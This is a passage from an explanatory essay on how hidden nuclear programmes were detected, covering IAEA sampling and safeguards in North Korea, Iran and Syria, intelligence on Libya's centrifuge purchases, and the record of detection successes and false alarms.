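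e^(0.0485*t*) − 1.

(The formula ignores the americium's own decay, which is slow.) A sample from mid-1992 would have about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 if the plutonium had been separated one year earlier, about 10 if two years earlier, and about 16 if three. One mixed sample could mislead, because a mixture of old and new plutonium gives an age in between. But if there had been only one campaign, every sample should have given the same age. The IAEA's samples pointed to at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

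Analysts also compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains relative to plutonium-239, and reprocessing does not change that ratio. Plutonium from a single batch of fuel should therefore match the traces left in that batch's waste. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the declared plutonium and waste did not match the agency's analysis, a mismatch suggesting that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in the 1970s had got into the tanks.

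Isotope ratios could show that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. A speck of dust has the same ratio whether it comes from a gram of plutonium or ten kilograms. The reactor had shut down for some weeks in 1989, long enough for the operators to replace some or all of its fuel, and American estimates of the hidden plutonium reached about 12 kilograms. To narrow the estimates, inspectors needed to measure the waste, because the total amount of fission products in it depended on how much fuel the laboratory had dissolved.

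### The demand for a special inspection

The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures at Yongbyon that North Korea's initial report had left out. Both looked like nuclear waste stores, and North Korea had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage, according to a United Nations account. IAEA officials had already visited one, a building, in September 1992. That autumn, workers covered and landscaped the other site.

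Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, first sought access to the buildings without making a formal demand. North Korea's atomic energy minister had earlier invited agency officials to see any site they liked. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December 1992, Blix asked to accept that invitation and collect samples. According to the IAEA's record, the minister's side replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". North Korea then refused any access and called the buildings military installations.

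In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection, the first time the IAEA had used this power against suspected undeclared material. Staff showed the board the satellite pictures in a closed session, and on 25 February the board backed him. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but did not open the two sites.

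Analysis of the samples had already given Blix a specific reason to want access to the waste, and the photographs showed where it might be. He would have had a weak case with the photographs alone, because a half-buried building at a nuclear complex proves very little. North Korea objected that the IAEA was acting on American intelligence. That was partly true, but it did not explain the americium in the samples.

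Inspectors kept visiting the declared facilities, but with less and less freedom. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea argued that these visits served only the "continuity of safeguards", meaning that they were to confirm it had diverted nothing since February 1993, not to reopen the question of what it had done before. Inspections stopped completely after September 1993. According to the IAEA, Blix reported to the board in December that safeguards had deteriorated further.

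Inspectors could also reconstruct the past from the roughly 8,000 fuel rods still in the reactor, because radiation measurements could show how long each had been inside. If these were the original rods from 1986, the operators could not have removed a full load of fuel in 1989. The IAEA asked to set aside a few hundred rods from chosen positions in the core. In May and June 1994, North Korea pulled the rods out quickly, without tracking their positions in the way the IAEA had asked. Blix told the Security Council that the agency had lost its chance to select rods for later measurement.

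The crisis ended in October 1994 with a deal between the United States and North Korea. North Korea froze the reactor and the laboratory, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but the deal postponed the special inspection for years, and it never took place. When North Korea disabled the seals and cameras in December 2002, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the country's 1992 declaration. Inspectors had shown within a few months in 1992 that the declaration was false, but more than 30 years later nobody outside North Korea can say how much plutonium it left out.

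### Swabs from a Tehran workshop

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, and inspectors then wanted to know whether Iran had ever tested centrifuges with uranium. Iran would have had to report such tests. It said it had developed the centrifuges from published designs and computer simulations. The IAEA doubted that anyone would build so large a plant without testing the centrifuges first.

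Suspicion fell on Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that had supposedly made watches. Iran let inspectors see part of it in March 2003 but did not allow them to take samples until August, and by then workers had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there between 1998 and 2002 with uranium hexafluoride imported in 1991. The tests also accounted for 1.9 kilograms of missing gas, which Iran had blamed on leaking valves.

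Some of the particles were highly enriched, which could have meant that Iran had made material close to weapons grade. Iran said that the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 the IAEA compared them with samples from parts that Pakistan supplied, and the results broadly supported Iran's explanation. The swabs had exposed a false statement about the tests, but treating them as proof that Iran had secretly made bomb fuel would have caused a false alarm.

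Iran never ratified the Additional Protocol but applied it voluntarily from the end of 2003 until February 2006, and again from 2016 to February 2021. In 2020 the IAEA asked under the protocol to visit two sites where it suspected old undeclared work, and Iran refused for months. Crisis Group noted that after an agreement on 26 August, inspectors took samples at one site and arranged to visit the other later in September. Samples from both sites contained uranium particles produced by human activity, some 17 years after the suspected work. Iran never explained the particles to the IAEA's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate on undeclared material and activities.

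### Cameras under the 2015 deal

The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA more access in Iran than any other country was allowing at the time. Inspectors tracked the things Iran would need for a secret enrichment plant. They followed uranium from the mines onwards. They also watched the workshops that made rotors, the spinning tubes inside centrifuges, and counted the finished machines. Detectors on the pipes at Natanz measured the enrichment level of the gas flowing through them. To supply a hidden plant, Iran would have had to divert parts or uranium from monitored sites, or build a second supply chain in secret.

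The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from 2019 Iran gradually broke the deal's limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Under a temporary compromise, IAEA cameras continued to record in the centrifuge workshops, but Iran held on to the recordings and promised to hand them over if the parties revived the deal. In June 2022, after the IAEA board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA has still not seen the recordings.

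Ordinary safeguards continued at the enrichment plants and still detected undeclared activity. In January 2023, inspectors who arrived unannounced at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Their swabs contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, above the 60 per cent Iran had declared. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA found no build-up of material at that level. Later that year, Iran withdrew its approval for several of the agency's most experienced enrichment inspectors.

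### Continuity of knowledge

By removing the cameras, Iran interrupted what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from a past measurement to the present. Inspectors cannot guard every cylinder, so they measure the material once, then seal the container or point a camera at the door. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual when they return, the old measurement still holds.

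Suppose now that the chain breaks for a year. When inspectors come back, they can weigh everything the state puts in front of them. To check that nothing is missing, they then do a sum:

opening stock + production and receipts − use and shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

Inspectors take the opening stock from their last measurement and the closing stock from the new one. For everything in between, they have only the state's own records, which a state that has diverted material will have adjusted. The sum can come to exactly zero even if the state produced material and hid it between the two measurements, because that material appears nowhere in the calculation.

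Inspectors can recover some of the knowledge they lose when they are denied access. Analysts can date some samples, as they did in North Korea, and roughly estimate past production from waste. After South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs, the IAEA checked years of output against the operating records. But South Africa was cooperating, and uranium and plutonium leave something to measure. Centrifuges do not, so if a workshop has made rotors unobserved for a year, inspectors can count the ones they are shown but cannot measure how many are elsewhere. The IAEA warned in 2022 that any new baseline for Iran would be uncertain, and that the uncertainty would grow the longer the gap in monitoring lasted. For centrifuge production, that gap is now approaching six years.

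### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day of the board's finding, Iran declared its Isfahan enrichment plant. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

Inspectors have had only intermittent access since then. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards new inspections, and by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). The next day the agency's board passed a resolution pressing Iran for information about its uranium, which prompted Iran to cancel the Cairo agreement (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). Inspections stopped when American and Israeli forces attacked again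 on 28 February 2026, and resumed on 1 June with three days at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Later that month, after a preliminary agreement to end the war, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected more inspections to follow (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But in November he told the board that inspectors had again visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, as Murphy reports. In December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

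The quantities in the table come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a report to the board dated 4 June 2026. The last column also uses Reuters' account of the agency's confidential November report.

| Item | Last known position | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Unverified; the IAEA believes much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan |
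| Uranium gas enriched up to 20, 5 and 2 per cent | 184.1, 6,024.4 and 2,391.1 kg on the same date | Unverified |
| Centrifuge production | Last access to the workshops in February 2021 | Number of machines unknown |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared 12 June 2025, never inspected | Exact location and contents unknown |
| Bushehr power plant | Under regular inspection | Inspected in the previous quarter |

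The stock in the first row matters most. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of its 440.9 kilograms and estimated the rest from operating records. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. That fits Grossi's warning, quoted in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

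Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Raising the whole stock to 90 per cent would take roughly 560 separative work units if the leftover uranium were still enriched to 20 per cent. At its stated capacity, the hall that Hecker saw at Yongbyon could in principle do that in under a month. Iran would need a site and enough working centrifuges, which are the other two things the IAEA cannot account for.

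The IAEA normally checks highly enriched uranium every month, but by December 2026 it had not done so for a year and a half. If inspectors entered the tunnels and found 400 kilograms, 41 kilograms would still be missing, which is almost exactly one significant quantity. The missing uranium might have leaked from cylinders crushed in the bombing, or it might be in a warehouse in another city. Escaped uranium hexafluoride leaves residues, so the wreckage could help inspectors decide between the two, but recovering 41 kilograms of residue from collapsed tunnels would be slow and never complete.

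Iran blames the attacks, and told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In September its ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The argument has some merit, since two of the states pressing hardest for inspections bombed the places they want inspected or supported the bombing. But the IAEA has repeatedly answered that no technical obstacle remains. The argument also doesn't explain why, in the months before the June 2026 report, inspectors could not visit the ten facilities other than Bushehr that the June 2025 strikes left untouched. Bomb damage doesn't prevent Iran from saying where the Isfahan plant is, either. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council,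 though Russia and China can veto any action there.

### Where access outdid satellites

When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later identified more than 20. Satellites could photograph all these sites, but nobody had worked out what most of them were for.

Partial access also gave outsiders a starting figure for Iran's uranium. Grossi's staff knew almost to the kilogram how much there was on a particular day, and they can plan their search for it around that figure. Inspectors have never measured any of North Korea's enriched uranium, so estimates have to start from guesses about how many centrifuges are running.

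The IAEA now has to monitor Isfahan remotely, much as it monitors Yongbyon. In February 2026 its analysts saw vehicles in commercial satellite images regularly visiting the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to inspect the stock, and Iran refused. The images gave the agency good reason to ask, but it could not tell from them whether anyone was moving the uranium cylinders, which are each about the size of a diver's air tank.

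Inspectors were much worse at finding places to inspect. They needed a defector's description of the calutrons in Iraq and American photographs of the waste sites in North Korea. They reached Kalaye Electric only after others had exposed Natanz.

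## Spies, defectors and intercepted shipments

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the IAEA relies heavily on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give it to find undeclared sites. Those agencies have chances to detect a secret bomb program because it requires parts that few countries make, a great deal of paperwork, and a large workforce rather than a few trusted people.

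A project with a large workforce is much harder to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about it has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving a foreign service something useful. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one leak in five years is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22 per cent. If 500 know, it is 1 − 0.999^2500, or about 92 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and people who fear for their families may leak far less, but the calculation shows why governments tell most workers on a secret site as little as possible.

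### Following the parts to Libya

Investigators can trace a centrifuge programme through its purchases. The rotors need unusually strong aluminium, steel or carbon fibre, the motors need special power supplies, and the pumps and valves have to withstand a corrosive gas. Few companies make these materials and parts well, and exporting countries require licences for many of them. A government under suspicion therefore buys through front companies, labels the goods as something harmless and ships them through a port with lax controls.

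Investigators work backwards from the order, first checking whether the stated buyer exists and could use the goods, then looking for other companies with the same address, directors or bank. Identifying a supplier is more useful than identifying a buyer, because a supplier has other customers.

The biggest discovery made this way was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. In 1976 Khan took Dutch and German centrifuge designs to Pakistan. He later sold the technology abroad through associates in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. In *Case Study: Libya* (2005), a US presidential commission called this "one-stop shopping" for would-be nuclear states.

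British intelligence picked up scattered clues about Khan's sales in the 1990s. By April 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, had evidence that he was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By July 2002 it had concluded that his network was central to Libya's whole nuclear weapons programme. American agencies had penetrated the network too, though most of the details remain secret.

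London and Washington then let Khan's business go on, because arrests would have cut off their information about his other customers. In 2003, Libya's progress began to worry them more. That October, they arranged with Germany and Italy to divert the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto. Five containers labelled "used machine parts" held thousands of centrifuge components from the Malaysian factory. Four days after the diversion, American officials showed photographs of the parts to their Libyan counterparts. They later handed over a disc with an intercepted conversation between Khan and the head of Libya's nuclear programme.

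On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Inspectors arrived the next month and soon shipped centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and weapon designs to the United States. However, one container of centrifuge parts had stayed on board the *BBC China* and reached Libya, as the Libyans themselves reported in March 2004.

The inspections gave outsiders a rare chance to check the intelligence agencies' assessments. American analysts knew fairly accurately what Libya had bought, but they overestimated what it could do with it. In 1999 they thought Libya might have a bomb as early as 2015, and in 2001 they moved that date up to 2007. Inspectors found that Libya had set up only small test groups of centrifuges and had not enriched any uranium. The commission criticised analysts for treating purchases as capabilities. It thought the volume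 of reports about purchases had encouraged this mistake.

According to the commission, satellites and other technical sensors added little information about Libya's nuclear programme. They were also of limited help with its chemical weapons, which analysts estimated less accurately. Analysts believed Libya had made up to about 100 tonnes of mustard agent and roughly 1,000 chemical bombs, but Libya declared about 24 tonnes and more than 3,500 unfilled bombs.

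It is less clear how far the intelligence caused Libya's change of course. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, called it "the key that opened the door", and Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, agrees. But Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, had wanted better relations with the West since the late 1990s, mainly to attract investment, and his officials had opened secret talks with Britain in March 2003, seven months before the seizure. The invasion of Iraq probably sped up his decision, and his engineers' slow progress made the programme easier to give up. The intelligence probably had more effect on what Libya admitted than on its decision to change course. The talks were faltering before the seizure, and afterwards Libyan officials could hardly deny having a centrifuge programme.

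### Who found Natanz?

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak and using front companies to buy the equipment (*The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance*, NDU Press, 2012). The group has been credited with discovering Natanz ever since.

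The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argues in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) doesn't deserve credit for the discovery. He relies mainly on Mark Hibbs, a specialist reporter who wrote in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. They had reconnaissance photographs of the site and information about Iran's purchases. Around mid-2002, before the NCRI's press conference, they gave the IAEA the coordinates, and its staff studied the site in commercial satellite images. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, confirmed the timing.

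The group also got an important detail wrong when it said that Natanz was for producing nuclear fuel. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, was the first to publicly identify the site as a centrifuge plant, after buying satellite photographs of it.

Lewis makes a good case that American intelligence made the discovery before the opposition group did, but he has less evidence on where the group got its information. He thinks somebody leaked the American findings to it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied the information. John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, credited opponents of the regime inside Iran, but Arms Control Wonk (2007) disputes this. The public record does not establish which account is correct.

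When ElBaradei visited Natanz in February 2003, Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 centrifuges planned for a pilot plant and was building underground halls for some 50,000 more. The discovery came early, before Iran had fed uranium into any of the machines there.

Satellites were more useful in Iran than in Libya. American analysts could watch Iran dig two enormous pits in open country, and they could interpret the digging because they also knew what Iran was buying. The IAEA could then raise the photographs of Natanz with Iran without relying on an exile group's word.

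The group that revealed Natanz had reasons to make Iran look dangerous. It was the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an organisation that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government and that the US State Department then listed as terrorist. Two years after revealing Natanz, the group said that Iran was aiming to have a bomb by the middle of 2005, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). That was two years earlier than even Israel expected, and the date passed without a bomb. An analyst has to check each of a source's claims separately, because a source can be right about a building and badly wrong about a timetable.

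### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA by letter that it was building a second enrichment plant, but did not say where. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the location of the plant, Fordow, which is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American officials said they had been following the site for several years, and that Iran had written only because it had learned that the site was no longer secret. Iran said it had told the agency voluntarily and in good time.

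In its defence, Iran argued that Code 3.1's old 180-day deadline for describing a new plant still applied, because it had stopped following the revised version in 2007. The IAEA replied that a state cannot drop the revised version on its own. Iran also said it had started converting the tunnels into an enrichment plant in the second half of 2007, but the agency had satellite images that showed construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006.

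The satellite images could not show what Iran intended to do with the tunnels on the military base. American officials said they had waited until early 2009, when several independent sources pointed to enrichment. They haven't said publicly who or what those sources were.

Inspectors visited Fordow in October 2009 and found pipes, cables and mounting points for about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges. The size of the hall was suspicious. That many centrifuges of the type Iran was using would have supplied perhaps 3,000 separative work units a year, while a large power reactor needs fuel worth about 100,000. But if Iran had fed them low-enriched uranium from Natanz, they could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one bomb a year. Intelligence had led outsiders to Fordow before it enriched anything, but Iran finished the plant and began enriching uranium there about two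 years later.

### A reactor in disguise

Syria began building a reactor in about 2001 at al-Kibar, a desert canyon site near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Senior American officials later described what they had known and when, in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

The first lead came in 2001, when American agencies received information about dealings between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians. When analysts reread older reports, they concluded that the dealings had probably begun as early as 1997. By 2003 they thought the two countries were working on something nuclear, largely because of who was involved. In 2005 they learned that the project was somewhere around Deir ez-Zor. They then searched satellite images and found a large, unidentified building.

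Analysts could not tell what the building was for. Syria had put thin outer walls and a false roof around the reactor hall to hide its resemblance to the reactor at Yongbyon. The only good older image showed the building after the disguise had gone up. The building also had no obvious ventilation or cooling system, since the cooling water was to come from the river through pipes to an underground tank.

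In the spring of 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building, during construction. The officials would not say where the photographs came from, but Israeli agents had reportedly copied them from the computer of a Syrian official visiting Vienna.

Photographs of a reactor prove little unless they come from the right building, so analysts compared the doors, windows and holes in the walls with those in the satellite images. In one case they traced a crawlspace in the interior photographs to a ventilation duct, and the duct to a window visible from above. The interior photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel, with openings for fuel and control rods arranged much like those in the Yongbyon reactor. The analysts also considered innocent explanations, but the building had no power lines for supplying electricity, the site lacked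 the turbines and fuel tanks of an oil-fired power station, and no pipes led away for irrigation.

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They had medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build it, and their confidence rose after the strike. They also believed that Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons, but with only low confidence, because they had found no weapon design work and no plant nearby for extracting the plutonium. President George W. Bush later wrote that he had turned down an Israeli request to bomb the reactor because his agencies could not confirm a weapons programme.

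Israel bombed the Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007. Syria had finished the pump house and pipeline a month earlier, and American officials thought the reactor was weeks or months from starting. After the bombing, Syria tried to remove the evidence, often at night or under tarpaulins. As its crews took the ruin apart, they uncovered the heavy concrete structures around the reactor. Satellites photographed these structures before Syria buried the site in late October, and the images matched the ground photographs.

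### The uranium behind the walls

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria refused to let the inspectors return and said the particles came from Israeli bombs, which the agency thought unlikely. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement.

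Little changed for the next 13 years. In 2024 Syria allowed inspectors to take samples at three other places connected with the reactor. The samples contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, and the new government gave the agency unrestricted access.

On 17 July 2026 Syria told the IAEA about another undeclared site, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). Inspectors who went there in August had to "tear down walls" to reach the material, Rafael Grossi said in Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). They confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods made in Syria, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. A reactor of the Yongbyon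 type holds roughly 50 tonnes, so Syria had made at least one full load. At the 2008 briefing, a reporter had asked where the fuel would come from, and the officials had no answer they could share.

Excavators at al-Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) describes a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated design similar to Yongbyon's, as the Americans had said in 2008. Grossi said the reactor was "almost completed", according to Zappei and Colborne's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The intelligence agencies had therefore been right about the reactor, but inspectors could prove it only after the government changed.

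Israel knew about a hidden uranium store before the IAEA did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israeli forces had watched a place they called Site 99 for about two years and bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. Syria's new officials told the Americans they had not known about the nuclear material there. An American official described the contents to Axios as yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, and "leftovers" from the reactor project. This was probably the store that the inspectors opened. If so, intelligence agencies knew where the uranium was but had a poor idea of its form.

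The Institute for Science and International Security said that the new findings did not show the full extent of Syria's plans for extracting plutonium or of North Korea's help. Grossi said that he currently had no instructions to investigate the North Korean connection further.

### Half a tonne of paper

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took about half a tonne of documents and discs from Iran's nuclear archive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed some of them on television on 30 April.

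The documents described the Amad Plan, which aimed to build five nuclear warheads and which Iran largely halted in 2003. The outline was already known, because the IAEA had concluded in 2015 that Iran made a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003. American intelligence had reached a similar view in 2007, reportedly with the help of intercepted conversations. According to the journalist Gareth Porter, who doubts much of the evidence against Iran, the people overheard included a senior officer complaining that the weapons work had stopped.

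The archive added names, places, photographs and designs. Some of these reportedly helped the IAEA choose the two sites where it found uranium particles in 2020. Iran called the documents forgeries, but the particles gave the agency physical evidence that didn't depend on trusting Israel.

The Iranian nuclear archive that Netanyahu displayed in 2018 included a plan to build five warheads, which no satellite could have supplied. Programmes keep such records because engineers can't coordinate years of work from memory, and Iran apparently wanted to preserve the knowledge. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects secret AI research to leave a paper trail for the same practical reason. But most of the work described in the archive was about 15 years old, so it could not show what Iran was doing in 2018. Netanyahu also had a motive for displaying it, since he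 wanted the United States to abandon the 2015 nuclear deal, which President Trump did eight days later.

### How late the discoveries came

The table shows when foreign intelligence agencies worked out what a project was, often years after they first noticed something.

| Project | Work began | Agencies identified it | State of the project then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya's centrifuge programme | 1995 | 2000–2002 | Equipment arriving, no working plant |
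| Natanz | About 2001 | By mid-2002 | Under construction |
| Al-Kibar | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Reactor a few months from completion |
| Fordow | Between 2002 and 2007 | Early 2009 | Under construction, no centrifuges |

In all four cases, the agencies identified the project before it had produced any material for a bomb, partly because nuclear projects are slow. Even if al-Kibar had started up in late 2007, a reactor of that size would have needed about a year to make enough plutonium for one bomb, and Syria would still have had to extract it. Israel wanted to act before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates.

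Luck also mattered. If the photographs of al-Kibar had not turned up, analysts might have kept looking at an unexplained building until the reactor began discharging warm water into the river. The table is also biased, because it includes only cases that have become public and omits any secret plant that nobody has found.

### Evidence that governments cannot show

An intelligence agency that explains how it knows something may lose the source, because each detail it releases makes it easier for the other government to work out who took a photograph or which telephone to stop using. If the agency withholds the details, outsiders have to take its word, and few were willing to do that after the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003.

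The US government kept its evidence on al-Kibar secret for more than seven months after the strike. Officials said they had feared publicity would provoke Syria to retaliate, but members of Congress complained of a "veil of secrecy", according to The Washington Times (2008). ElBaradei criticised the United States for not sharing the information sooner, and Israel for bombing the site before his inspectors could examine it. By the time they arrived, Syria had removed most of the evidence and put up a new building on the site.

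Governments sometimes protect their sources by helping somebody else find the evidence. In 2002 the Americans gave the IAEA little more than the coordinates of Natanz and Arak, and the agency's staff could then examine the sites in photographs that anyone could buy. Similarly, after the seizure of the *BBC China*, American officials could show Libya the centrifuge parts without revealing who had told them about the ship. This works only if there is something to photograph or seize. An overheard conversation between officials can't be checked independently in the same way, and if a government publishes the recording, the speakers learn that somebody was listening.

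## How often nuclear detection succeeded, failed or raised false alarms

Outsiders found hidden nuclear projects at Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar, but a few successes do not give a success rate. Calculating one requires knowing how many projects existed and how many alarms were false. Nobody knows how many projects stayed hidden, so every published rate is partly a guess.

### A clean record with few tests

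Baker reviewed how three kinds of nuclear agreement were monitored: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest system in wide use has no known major failure, but weaker systems did fail. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a bomb while a member, but ordinary safeguards missed the secret work in six of the seven. North Korea was the only case in which the inspectors' own measurements exposed a violation early.

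IAEA members created the Additional Protocol to close this gap, but it has hardly been tested. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the protocol. The nearest case is Iran, where inspectors used the protocol to find traces of undeclared work. A perfect record on so few tests proves little, because a system that catches only 37 per cent of violators would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

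The record on declared material looks stronger, because inspectors have checked such material for half a century and Baker finds no attempt to divert a significant quantity of it. But Iraq planned such a diversion in 1990, and the Gulf War stopped the plan before inspectors had to detect it.

Extensively monitored treaties between Washington and Moscow have produced one serious accusation of secret cheating. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, though inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001. The present network for monitoring test bans detected all six North Korean explosions. In 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear test, and experts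 still disagree about what it was.

The IAEA is slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The backlog was about as large before the pandemic.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed secret. Governments usually want others to know about their bombs, since a secret weapon deters nobody, and new leaders often reveal what old ones hid. These are decent reasons, but deterrence gives a government no reason to reveal a project it quietly gave up halfway. Israel and South Africa did not promptly announce even their finished weapons.

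### Scoring the forecasters

Intelligence agencies leave more records than inspectors do, and several scholars have scored those records for accuracy. In the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller scored 199 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. About 78 per cent were right. Another 54 assessments were too vague to score. The counts in the table are calculated from Miller's percentages.

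| Period | "Will seek weapons" | Wrong (false alarms) | "Will not" | Wrong (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |

Analysts flagged a little over three-quarters of the real cases in both periods, but the share of innocent cases they wrongly flagged fell from 72 per cent to 8 per cent. In the 1950s analysts assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want one, and they were wrong about Canada, Italy, Japan and Sweden, among others.

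Forecasters in 1957 and 1958 were also far too confident. Miller coded 14 of their forecasts as certain, and only six came true. In the 1960s, 29 of the 31 forecasts coded as certain came true. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) shows that this kind of overconfidence persists, based on more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 security officials from NATO countries and their partners.

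The forecasts improved most for Japan and Western Europe, but the first American reconnaissance satellites concentrated on China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, so better satellites do not explain the improvement. Even in India, the satellites did little to help analysts judge whether the government wanted a bomb. Miller's results are hard to apply to closed states because 40 of the 199 assessments cover West Germany and Japan, neither of which was hard to visit. One important miss was Israel's weapons programme. In January 1961 an American committee held a post-mortem on why the agencies had taken so long to notice it.

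Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, examined American intelligence on 16 countries thought to have pursued the bomb, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. The United States overestimated what nine of them could do. Montgomery blamed the influence of existing policy, with warnings growing more alarming as relations with a country worsened. He returned to these errors in a 2014 article with Adam Mount.

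His example, in June 2010, was North Korea, where he thought the American claim of a uranium enrichment programme looked dubious. That November, Hecker visited the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. The Americans may still have exaggerated in 2002, but the episode shows that a scholar may count an estimate as a false alarm simply because nobody has found the plant yet.

Alex Bollfrass came to nearly the opposite view after comparing American, British, and East and West German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He wrote in Good Authority that well over 90 per cent of American and British estimates were correct, while half of the East and West German estimates were wrong. When the agencies were wrong, they usually underestimated the programmes. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

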